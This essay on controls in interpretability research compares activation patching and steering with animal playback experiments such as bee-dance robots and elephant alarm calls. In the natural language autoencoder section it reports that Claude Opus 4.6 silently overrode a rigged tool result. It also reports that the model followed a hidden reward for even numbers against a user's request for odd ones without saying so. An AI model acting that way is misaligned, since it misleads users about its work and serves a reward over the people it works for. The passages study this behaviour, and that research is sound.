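In the 1890s, Richard Garner played newly arrived rhesus monkeys a "salutation" recorded from another group. They became excited, and Garner took this as evidence that both groups used the same word. Allen points out in *If I could talk to the animals* that the monkeys had never heard a playback before, and that other sounds might have excited them just as much. By contrast, Seyfarth and Cheney discussed controls in a 1977 letter to Marler, before their experiments. Allen considers this progress in experimental design as important as the improvement in loudspeakers.

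The 1980 paper reports no trials with a neutral sound, so the three alarm calls served as controls for one another. This works well for the differences between responses, since monkeys that were merely startled by a noise from a bush should have reacted in the same way to all three calls. The comparison is less informative about the responses they shared. After every type of alarm, the monkeys looked towards the loudspeaker and scanned their surroundings more, and they might have done the same after a harmless call. An ethologist would test this by adding a neutral call from the same species, such as one that monkeys give while feeding, at a similar loudness.

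The more a control resembles the signal, the more informative it is. King, Soltis and colleagues (2010), in *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants*, first played elephants the buzzing of disturbed bees, with white noise as the control. The elephants retreated from the buzzing, gave distinctive rumbles, and shook their heads and dusted themselves more than after white noise. But white noise differs from buzzing in many ways, so the comparison shows mainly that elephants don't flee from every loud sound. In a second experiment, the team played the rumbles to other elephants. The control was rumbles with a lower second formant, one of the resonances of the vocal tract. The elephants moved further and faster after the rumbles that bees had provoked. This is a stricter test because both sounds were elephant rumbles.

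Controls can also show that a response is learned. In an experiment Fischer describes, researchers flew a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, and played its sound to them over the following days. The monkeys scanned the sky more after the drone sound than after control sounds. Without those controls, the scanning could have been a reaction to any odd noise.

### Random vectors, random dictionaries and untrained networks

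In patching, the simplest control is a random change of the same size. If $h_s$ is the source activation and $h_b$ the baseline activation, the patch adds the vector $h_s - h_b$ to the baseline run. The researcher draws, say, 100 random vectors of the same length, adds each to $h_b$ instead, and calculates the normalised effects. Disturbance alone could explain a patch effect of 0.75 if some of the random effects reach 0.7, but not if they all lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

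The random-vector control resembles white noise in the elephant experiment and has a similar weakness. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any given direction, which is about 2% for 2,000 dimensions. It therefore has little effect along any one direction that the later layers use, and most real activations will have a larger effect. A better control is an unrelated feature, or the difference between two activations from unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length. If patching in the difference between "cat" and "dog" also made "Paris" more likely, the label "France" would be in doubt.

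Other controls test the method that found the feature, or the role of training.

| Control | What it has in common with the real test | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Size of the change | Any disturbance of this size would do |
| Unrelated feature | Size, and a direction found in real activations | Any realistic change would do |
| Partly random autoencoder | The search for features and the way of scoring them | Almost any dictionary of directions would do |
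| Untrained network | The architecture and the input texts | The result does not depend on what the network learned |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argues for such comparisons. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was common at the time. Of 8,064 small volumes in the scan, 16 appeared to respond to the photographs. The threshold allowed one false positive in a thousand, so about eight were expected by chance, and no apparent responses remained after the neuroscientists corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an interpretation as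 a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

Patching carries the same risk when researchers use it to search. If a researcher patches 2,000 components one at a time and keeps those with larger effects than 99% of the random controls, about 20 will pass even if none of the 2,000 matters. The researcher can set a stricter threshold or retest the components that passed on new prompts, where most of those that passed by chance should fail.

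Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the untrained-network control in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of trained language models and of models with random weights, and the features from both received similar label scores. A random network still processes real text, and its activations differ from word to word, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words. A good label score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the concept in the label.

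Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on label scores. They did equally well in an intervention that used features to edit a model's output, scoring 0.73 against 0.72 for the fully trained ones. In predicting a property from a few features, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. In a separate test on artificial data, where the true features were known, ordinary autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features. A successful edit can therefore show that a direction affects the output without showing that the autoencoder has found the units the network uses.

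Untrained networks are also a useful control for patching. Even in a network with random weights, replacing the whole residual stream gives an effect of exactly 1, as long as the source and baseline outputs differ. Replacing a large part of it may give an effect close to 1. So if a researcher patches half the components of a trained model and reports an effect of 0.9, the result means little until they have tried the same patch on an untrained copy.

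## Separating the proposed meaning from cues that accompany it

A good control stimulus shows that a response depends on something specific to the signal, but it doesn't identify what, because a signal often carries several kinds of information and playing back the whole signal presents them all together. The honeybee dance is one such signal. Biologists argued for decades about whether other bees use the directions to food in the dance, though both sides agreed that the dance contains them.

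### The dance and the smell of the dancer

A honeybee that has found good food returns to the dark hive and dances on the vertical comb. The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch decoded the dance in the 1940s. *The Honeybee Dance-Language Controversy* (Gadagkar, 1996) explains the code. The dancer runs forward while waggling its body about 13 times a second, circles back and repeats the run. The angle between the run and straight up equals the angle between the food and the sun, so a run 60° to the right of vertical means the food is 60° to the right of the sun. Longer runs mean the food is farther away.

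The dancer also carries the scent of the food on its body. Von Frisch reported in his Nobel lecture that when foragers had fed at a place scented with peppermint, the bees they recruited swarmed around peppermint bowls elsewhere in the meadow and ignored bowls of lavender, fennel and thyme oil. When the scent at the feeding place changed, the recruits went to the new scent instead. Smell was therefore part of the theory from the start. But a dance about a real food source always comes with the smell of that source, so a recruit that arrives there could have followed either the dance or the smell.

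### Wenner's case for odour

In 1967 the biologists Adrian Wenner and Dennis Johnson argued that honeybee recruits find food by smell and don't use the directions in the dance. They accepted that a human can read distance and direction from the dance, but a pattern that an observer can read need not matter to the animals. Fireflies flash at a rate that varies with temperature, and some moths tremble after a flight for a time that depends on the distance flown, but nobody regards either pattern as a message. The same objection applies to a probe that reads a property from a network's activations, because the network may not use that property.

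In Wenner and Johnson's own explanation, a bee that already knows a feeding place has learned to associate it with its smell. When a nestmate comes home with that smell, the bee flies back from memory and needs no directions. They proposed that a newcomer leaves the hive, flies 200 metres or more downwind, and searches for the combination of odours it noticed on the dancer, including those of the food, the surrounding plants and other feeding bees.

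Some evidence fitted this account well. Newcomers took up to ten minutes to reach a site that was 30 seconds away by direct flight, and most of those that left the hive never found it. Wenner also set out four feeding sites in a line, at 200, 300, 400 and 500 metres. Foragers from one hive fed only at the 500-metre site, so their dances could indicate only that distance. If recruits used the dances, most should have turned up there, but 9% did, while 85% turned up at the two middle sites. Recruits from a second hive, whose foragers fed at all four sites, were spread in much the same way. Wenner concluded that both sets of bees were searching around the centre of the area that smelled of food.

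In reply to a similar experiment, von Frisch argued that recruits bound for a distant site had to pass over the nearer ones, where the same scent and the sight of feeding bees could stop them, especially in that day's strong wind. Earlier evidence also counted against smell alone. When von Frisch blocked the bees' view of the sky and tilted the hive until the comb lay flat, the dances no longer indicated a direction, and recruits searched in all directions. Within minutes of his tilting the comb upright again, recruits searched mainly towards the food, although the smell had not changed.

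This is hard to explain by odour, but in all of von Frisch's experiments the dance pointed to the place where foragers were feeding. A critic could always look for another attraction there, as Wenner did, because each new control excluded only one possible attraction. The critics asked for control sites with identical odours and equal numbers of feeding bees, and for an experimental site away from the centre of the others.

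### Gould's lamp

James Gould took a different approach in 1975, with an experiment in which the dance pointed to a place the dancers had never visited. The experiment relied on two facts about bees. If bees on the comb can see the sun, or a lamp bright enough to pass for it, they measure the angle of a dance from that light instead of from vertical. They also have three small simple eyes, the ocelli, which detect how bright the light is.

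The experiment worked as follows.

1. Gould let foragers feed at one site and painted over their ocelli.
2. A bright lamp shone on the comb. The painted dancers did not respond to it, so they danced relative to gravity, as they would in the dark.
3. The other bees had unpainted ocelli. They took the lamp for the sun and measured the dance from the lamp.
4. Gould watched to see where the recruits arrived.

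Suppose that the food lies 60° to the right of the sun and the lamp shines from 90° to the right of vertical. A painted dancer runs 60° to the right of vertical. To a recruit that measures from the lamp, the run points 30° to the left of the light, so outdoors the recruit should fly 30° to the left of the real sun. That is 90° away from the food. In general, if the dancer's angle is $\theta$ and the lamp's is $\lambda$, both measured from vertical, the two hypotheses predict these directions:

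$$\text{odour: } \theta \qquad\qquad \text{dance: } \theta - \lambda$$

Recruits tracking the smell of the food or of the foragers should still have gone to the real feeding site. The recruits instead went to the site that the misread dance indicated, so cues from the real site can't explain where they went. An experimenter could also set the size of the error by choosing where to place the lamp.

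Gould's experiment showed that bees can use the dance's directions, but how often they do so was still unknown. Gould did not conclude that smell was unimportant. Hasenjager, Hoppitt and Leadbeater (2020), in *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees*, quote a remark that the dance's spectacular nature may have led people to exaggerate its role in ordinary foraging.

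### A mechanical dancer

Gould's dancers were live bees, so their dances might have included signals that nobody had noticed. Gadagkar points out that a stricter test would present only the parts of the dance that researchers believe they understand. Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues did this in *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model* (1992), using a brass bee coated in beeswax. Its wings were a piece of razor blade that vibrated at about 280 Hz, and a computer controlled its movements. Earlier models had failed to recruit any bees. This one spent 12 hours in the hive to pick up the colony's smell, because otherwise the bees were liable to attack it.

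To test direction, the team placed eight baits in a circle 370 metres from the hive, 45° apart. The baits all had the same scent and contained no food. On two consecutive days with the same wind, the robot indicated directions 90° apart. Both times, about 80% of the bees observers saw were at the bait in the indicated direction. Observers saw only 22 bees on one day and 33 on the other, but odour alone can't easily explain why most of them were at a different bait when the robot indicated a different direction.

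The results for distance were weaker. In two experiments, 20% and 36% of the bees appeared at baits at least 1,000 metres away when the robot indicated 1,500 metres, compared with 4% and 7% when it indicated 250 metres. The difference was statistically significant, but most bees searched near the hive whichever distance the robot indicated.

Because the robot was programmable, Michelsen and colleagues could also make parts of the dance indicate different locations. In one version, the waggle run pointed one way and the figure-of-eight path pointed the opposite way. About half the bees went in the direction of the waggle run and fewer than a tenth in the direction of the path. In another, the waggle run lasted as long as it would for food at 250 metres and the return run as long as it would for food at 1,500 metres, or the reverse. The bees' searches depended mainly on the waggle run. These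 components always match in a live dance, so watching real dancers could not have separated their effects.

In *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018) found gaps in the work of Michelsen and colleagues, who did not report whether any bees followed their robot's dance. The test sites also carried a scent, and the recruits' routes were unknown. Landgraf and colleagues built a new robot and filmed the bees around it. On 8 of 13 days, bees followed it through at least three waggle runs in a row, as they would a live dancer. The team then tracked some of the followers by radar and reported that these bees adjusted their flights to the robot's directions. Many of them already knew one or both of two feeding sites, and in most tests the robot advertised one of those sites. Knowing the sites made the bees easier to recruit,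 but it meant they could also draw on memory to find them.

Radar had already helped to explain the slow arrivals that Wenner emphasised. Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, attached small transponders to recruits that had followed live dancers. The recruits flew roughly straight in the indicated direction for about the indicated distance, then searched in loops. Recruits released away from the hive flew the same distance and direction from their release point, to a place with no feeder. The dance therefore brings a bee to roughly the right area, where it may need smell or sight to find the food. Long journeys and frequent failures are compatible with bees following the dance's directions and then searching by odour.

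The interpretation of the waggle dance is still changing. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, conclude that recruits also expect to find prominent landscape features that the dancer experienced. If so, a recruit gets more from the dance than a distance and a direction.

### How much each cue matters in the hive

Hasenjager and colleagues measured what Gould had left open. They trained 190 marked bees from four colonies to visit one of two feeders, which were far apart and each 200 metres from the hive. On the day before the test, both feeders offered food with the same scent. On the test day, one feeder was full and the other empty. The bees that found their feeder empty could be recruited to a site they had never visited, while the others could return to one they knew.

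The team filmed the bees in the hive and recorded three kinds of contact with foragers from the full feeder: following a dance, taking nectar from a forager's mouth, and touching a forager's body with the antennae. The last two provide the scent but no directions. The team then used a statistical model to estimate how well each network of contacts predicted the order in which bees reached the feeder, and from this estimated the share of arrivals due to each kind of contact. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

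| Type of contact | 56 recruitments to a new site | 67 returns to a known site |
|---|---|---|
| Following a dance | 93.4% (76.4–97.9) | 14.8% (5.6–25.3) |
| Taking nectar | 0.1% (0–7.6) | 10.5% (0.7–33.1) |
| Touching with antennae | 4.6% (0–21.6) | 37.7% (6.5–73.7) |

The bees needed the dance to find a new site, as von Frisch had argued. For returns to a known site, contacts that carry scent explained more arrivals than dances did, which agrees with Wenner's view of experienced bees. However, the uncertainty intervals for returns are too wide to rank the contacts with confidence, and another 37% of returns were explained by none of these contacts or dances. The experiment also favoured the dance in one respect, because the recruits already knew the scent and did not need to learn it from a nestmate. Hasenjager and colleagues cite an estimate that only 12–25% of dance-following concerns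 new sites. Wenner was wrong that newcomers do not use the dance's directions, but he correctly described much of what happens in a hive.

### Interchange interventions with conflicting cues

The bee experiments suggest two standards for interpretability. Researchers should test a label on cases where it and rival labels predict different outcomes, as Gould did with the lamp. They should also be able to construct a new signal from their interpretation and predict its effect, as Michelsen and colleagues did with the robot.

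Interchange interventions, which combine a patch with a specific prediction, can meet the standard set by Gould's lamp. The researcher writes a simple procedure that the network might be following, names its variables, and proposes that a particular activation holds one of them. The researcher then uses the procedure to predict what the network should output if only that variable takes its value from another prompt.

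Suppose a researcher thinks an activation encodes which country a city is in. The baseline prompt is "In London, people pay in", and the researcher patches in activations from the same prompt with other cities in place of London. A rival hypothesis is that the activation might instead encode the local language.

| Source city | Prediction if it holds the country | Prediction if it holds the language |
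|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Euros | Euros |
| Munich | Euros | Euros |
| Geneva | Francs | Euros |
| Zurich | Francs | Euros |

A successful patch from Lyon supports both hypotheses equally, much as a recruit's arrival at the feeder supported both sides in the bee dispute. Only the Swiss cities can distinguish between them. Researchers usually report the share of patches that produce the predicted output, which can hide this problem. If 90 of 100 source cities resemble Lyon and Munich, an activation that holds the language will score 90% under the label "country", even though it will score zero on the ten cities where the hypotheses predict different outputs. Researchers should therefore report the conflicting cases separately.

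Huang, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark on a similar principle in *RAVEL* (2024). It covers things with several known attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language. An intervention gets a high score only if it changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others unchanged.

The conflict can be in the prompt itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. If the tool had returned 491, an observer would probably have assumed that the model was copying its result. A separate analysis of the network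 indicated that the model had worked out its own answer before calling the tool, and that this answer outweighed the tool's.

### Directions that work only when patched

An activation usually holds many variables, so researchers often patch only one direction in it. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h_b$ the baseline activation and $h_s$ the source activation, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big[(h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

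A program can search for the direction that best produces the predicted outputs. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a search can find a direction that produces those outputs even though the network doesn't use it to carry the variable.

Consider two perpendicular directions. Along $u_1$, the activations for France and Germany differ by an amount $\delta$, but the later layers ignore this direction. Along $u_2$, the activations for the two countries are the same, but the later layers would respond if they differed. Patching either direction alone does nothing. Patching $u_1$ changes something the later layers ignore, and patching $u_2$ replaces a number with the same number. Now take the direction halfway between them, $v = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The formula gives

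$$h' = h_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,u_1 + \frac{\delta}{2}\,u_2$$

The patch has shifted the activation along $u_2$, which the difference between the two countries never does in ordinary runs. The output may change to "Paris", and the researcher may conclude that $v$ represents the country. But the patch used a difference that normally has no effect on the output to trigger an otherwise dormant response. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found an example in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. The effect of one direction fell sharply when they removed the part of it that doesn't affect the later layers.

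In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include even an intuitive and desirable explanation. A network may spread a real variable over many directions, some of which don't affect the later layers. Wu and colleagues also attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the search, but they credited the criticism with advancing the field.

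In practice, the checks that the example suggests matter more than the argument about definitions. The researcher can patch the parts of a direction separately, much as Michelsen and colleagues varied the parts of the dance, and can also patch the whole component. If one direction has a large effect and the whole component has almost none, something is probably wrong, although another part of the component could be cancelling the effect. The researcher should also test the direction on kinds of prompts that the search did not use.

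Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) later showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the search needs limits. If it can use sufficiently complicated curved transformations of the activations as well as straight directions, it can match a network to almost any procedure. On the task with Mary and John, it reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Such a search therefore needs the untrained-network control too.

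### Editing an explanation and predicting the effect

Steering can meet the standard set by the robot bee if researchers derive the steering vector from their interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One describes an activation from the model under study in English, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The researchers trained the two together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. In the finished versions, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

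Researchers can then change the description. Let $R$ be the model that rebuilds activations, $z$ the original description and $z'$ the edited one. The steering vector is the difference between the two rebuilt activations,

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$$

and the researchers steer the model with it.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

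Like a patch from Lyon, this result has two possible explanations. The edit may have changed the model's plan, or the vector may just make the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited description mentioned mice repeatedly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and their other test separates the two explanations. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions to the model included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the resulting vector. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not by itself produce odd numbers.

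The vector might instead represent disapproval in general, which could make the model follow the user's request more carefully regardless of what the formula rewarded. To test this, researchers could have the user ask for an even number while the formula penalises even numbers, and then change "penalty" to "reward" in the description. If the model tracks which numbers the formula rewards, it should give even numbers more often. If the vector only adds or removes disapproval, the edit should not make the model more obedient. The random vector is also a weak control, for the same reasons as in patching. A vector from an unrelated edit to the same description would be better.

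The effect might also come entirely from the model that rebuilds activations. That model began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may turn any text about penalties into a useful steering vector, whether or not the original description was accurate. To test this, researchers could make the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation, or in a text they wrote themselves. If the resulting vector worked equally well, the experiment would show that the method steers well but would not support the original description.

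This matters because the descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model was reading and found that the descriptions often got the theme right and the details wrong. For example, a description might name a particular historical source when the text only concerned the same period. They also checked whether the two models were using the wording as a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a successful edit to the word "reward" supports only the claim about the reward, and the other claims in the same description need separate tests.

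## Preparing stimuli that the receiver processes normally

A monkey that hears a badly distorted call may respond to the distortion or not respond at all, and researchers can learn little about natural calls from either result. Patching and steering carry a similar risk, because they can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce.

### Recordings, edits and synthetic signals

A natural recording keeps everything in the original call, including details no researcher has noticed, so it is the safest way to find out whether a call has any effect. However, it can't show which part of the call matters. Researchers can test one part by editing the recording, as King and colleagues did when they shifted one resonance in elephant rumbles, but editing may create combinations of sounds that no animal makes. Synthetic signals give researchers the most control, but they only work if the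 researchers know which properties to include.

Receivers sometimes respond to synthetic stimuli as they do to natural ones. *What artifice can and cannot tell us about animal behavior* (Powell and Rosenthal, 2017) cites experiments in which female túngara frogs did not distinguish natural calls from a synthetic call defined by 12 numbers. Researchers have also synthesised calls that the frogs' ancestors may have made, which nobody could record.

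Images are harder to reproduce. A video screen mixes three colours chosen for human eyes, so other animals may see the wrong colours, and a flat image lacks some cues to depth. Robots provide depth but introduce other problems. A robot frog's artificial vocal sac, for example, makes a mechanical noise as it inflates, and real frogs may respond to the noise.

Powell and Rosenthal argue that better technology alone will not make such experiments easier to interpret. Sharper screens have solved some problems, but more complex stimuli introduce new ones. Researchers should choose questions that suit their equipment, so a video might test responses to movement but not colour. They should also compare responses to the artificial animal with responses to a live one of the same kind, and check how subjects respond to the background alone. Without these checks, a weak response is hard to interpret.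 *Searching for the origins of musicality across species* mentions the concern that artificial stimuli lead researchers to underestimate what animals can do.

A strong response does not prove that the stimulus was accurate. For *Species Identity Cues in Animal Communication* (2009), Ord and Stamps built robot lizards that performed the territorial display of the yellow-chinned anole, a Puerto Rican species. They matched the robots' movements and throat-flap colour to those of live animals. More wild males responded to a displaying robot than to a motionless one, so the robot worked as a stimulus. But over 200 playbacks, the males were just as aggressive when it performed the display of a Jamaican species they had never met. A robot with the wrong head movements would therefore also have passed the comparison with a motionless one.

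### Loudness, position and background noise

In open air, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A call that measures 80 decibels at one metre measures about 60 at ten metres. If a loudspeaker ten metres away delivers 80 decibels to the listener, the call may seem to come from a monkey only a metre away, or may not sound like a monkey at all. Researchers can avoid this by measuring live calls at a known distance and setting the loudspeaker to match that level at the same distance.

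Distance also degrades a call, because vegetation adds echoes and high frequencies fade fastest. A call recorded from 30 metres away and played to a receiver another 30 metres away is degraded twice, so close recordings are better. The loudspeaker should be at a height from which the animal would call.

Recordings also contain wind, insects and equipment noise. If all the leopard alarms were recorded on a windy day and all the control calls on a calm one, the listeners may be responding to the wind. In a laboratory, researchers can play sounds against silence, but Powell and Rosenthal point out that images have no such neutral background, since a black screen makes some animals more conspicuous than others.

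In a steering experiment, researchers choose the steering strength, $\alpha$, which corresponds to the volume of a playback, and the layer and token, which correspond to the position of the loudspeaker. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1, the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

### Supernormal stimuli

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. In an experiment published in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck offered chicks a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip. The rod looked little like a gull, but it drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Such an artificial stimulus, which exaggerates certain cues and draws a stronger response than the real thing, is called a supernormal stimulus.

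The rod is good evidence about which cues make chicks peck, but poor evidence about how strongly they respond to a parent or what a parent looks like.

Steering experiments often use exaggerated signals too. Ronge and colleagues describe an Anthropic demonstration in which researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum natural activation. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". The feature can evidently make the model mention bridges, but the demonstration doesn't show what it does at its usual strength.

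### Reaching the right answer by the wrong route

The red rod presumably works through the same visual system that responds to real bills. An artificial activation might instead trigger a response that is dormant on ordinary inputs, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, including adding the average difference between two classes and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

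A patch can fall outside the range of natural activations even when every number in it comes from a real activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. A patch that takes its first coordinate from (1, 0) and its second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues also built a small network that makes the consequences easy to follow. Four numbers feed into three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network classifies the input as A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The steering vector is the average A activation minus the average B activation.

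| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 + vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 + vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Steering changes the answer to "A" for both B1 and B2, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would count them as equal successes. With B2, the change happens through unit 1, which the network also uses for A1. With B1, it happens through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations.

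Both steered activations are about 0.87 from their nearest natural neighbour, so this distance cannot distinguish them. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation to the nearest point between natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. The effect disappears for B1, as it should. It also disappears for B2, because the point halfway between A1 and A2 gives a total of zero, and an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural.

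### Telling harmless from harmful divergence

Some divergence makes no difference. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh$$

and the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received anyway. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, but stress that harm depends on the claim. Somebody who claims only that a vector makes a model write formally need not care how it does so. The route does matter if the claim is that the model itself uses this direction when it writes formally.

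In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to test whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to identify the interventions that succeeded only because of them. The models had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" in one task, and make a verb agree with its subject in the other.

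They then scored several warning measures. Each score in the table is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Measure | Pathway pushes single units outside their natural range | Only the combination of units is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
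| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting each later unit to its natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also moving later activations towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from wrong-route ones, because the wrong-route successes tended to be closer. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention is sound.

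The other two measures show how much of the preference for an answer disappears when the intervention is rerun with later units kept close to their behaviour on ordinary prompts with that answer. They work well when single units behave abnormally, but are unreliable when each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is new.

Automated searches for a direction are especially likely to find such pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed single units out of range, 81–100% of the searches' successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

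Planted pathways can't show how common the problem is in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied on units outside their natural range. The main exception came when they barred the search in Qwen2.5-7B from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, and 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement looked suspicious. These figures are reassuring only about pathways with abnormal single units, because the same test caught 80–94% of those when they were planted but at most 2.6% of planted pathways with abnormal combinations of units.

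### Steering along curves

If natural activations lie along a curve, steering in a straight line between two of them produces activations that are off the curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues found such a curve in a small Llama 3.2 model (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026). They gave the model long series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

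They then tried to raise the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for 700 raised the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve raised the mean and left the spread close to 100. A researcher who steered only in a straight line might have concluded that the model can't represent the mean separately from the spread.

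A wide spread can also occur naturally. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions also spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight-line steering may imitate a series that has just changed better than it imitates one with a steady mean of 500. Comparing the activations under steering with those after a real switch would help to settle this.

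Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring days. The table shows how much the outputs differed from the model's natural ones over the whole path, so lower is better.

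| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones. The advantage probably depends on how curved the activations are and how strongly the researcher steers. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in artificial data, straight-line steering failed badly once the curvature was high, and that stronger steering made the failure worse.

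These tasks all involve numbers or ordered lists, which makes the curves easy to find, but a feature such as "formal language" has no obvious sequence of values to fit a curve through. A natural-looking output also doesn't prove that the model processed the input normally, since Liu and Chen's planted pathways produced the expected answers.

### Checking strength, side effects and ordinary prompts

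A dose-response curve shows how the effect of steering changes with its strength. Sarfati and colleagues note that weak steering can have a negligible effect and very strong steering can produce degenerate output, so a result at a single strength is hard to interpret. Researchers should test several strengths, including negative ones, and report each as a multiple of the feature's natural maximum. They should also measure an unrelated ability at every strength. The invented figures below show how this might look for a "formal language" feature.

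| Strength (natural maximum = 1) | Emails judged formal | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 45% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 75% | 40% |

The result at strength 1 is good evidence for the label, because the emails change while arithmetic does not. At strength 3 the feature resembles the red rod. At strength 8 the model is malfunctioning, so the small further gain in formality provides little evidence about the feature. If formality had increased only at strength 8, the label would have almost no support.

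Researchers can also try to produce the same change through the prompt, for example by telling the model that the email is for a judge. If steering and the prompt change the same aspects of the writing, steering is more likely to be reproducing something the model does naturally.

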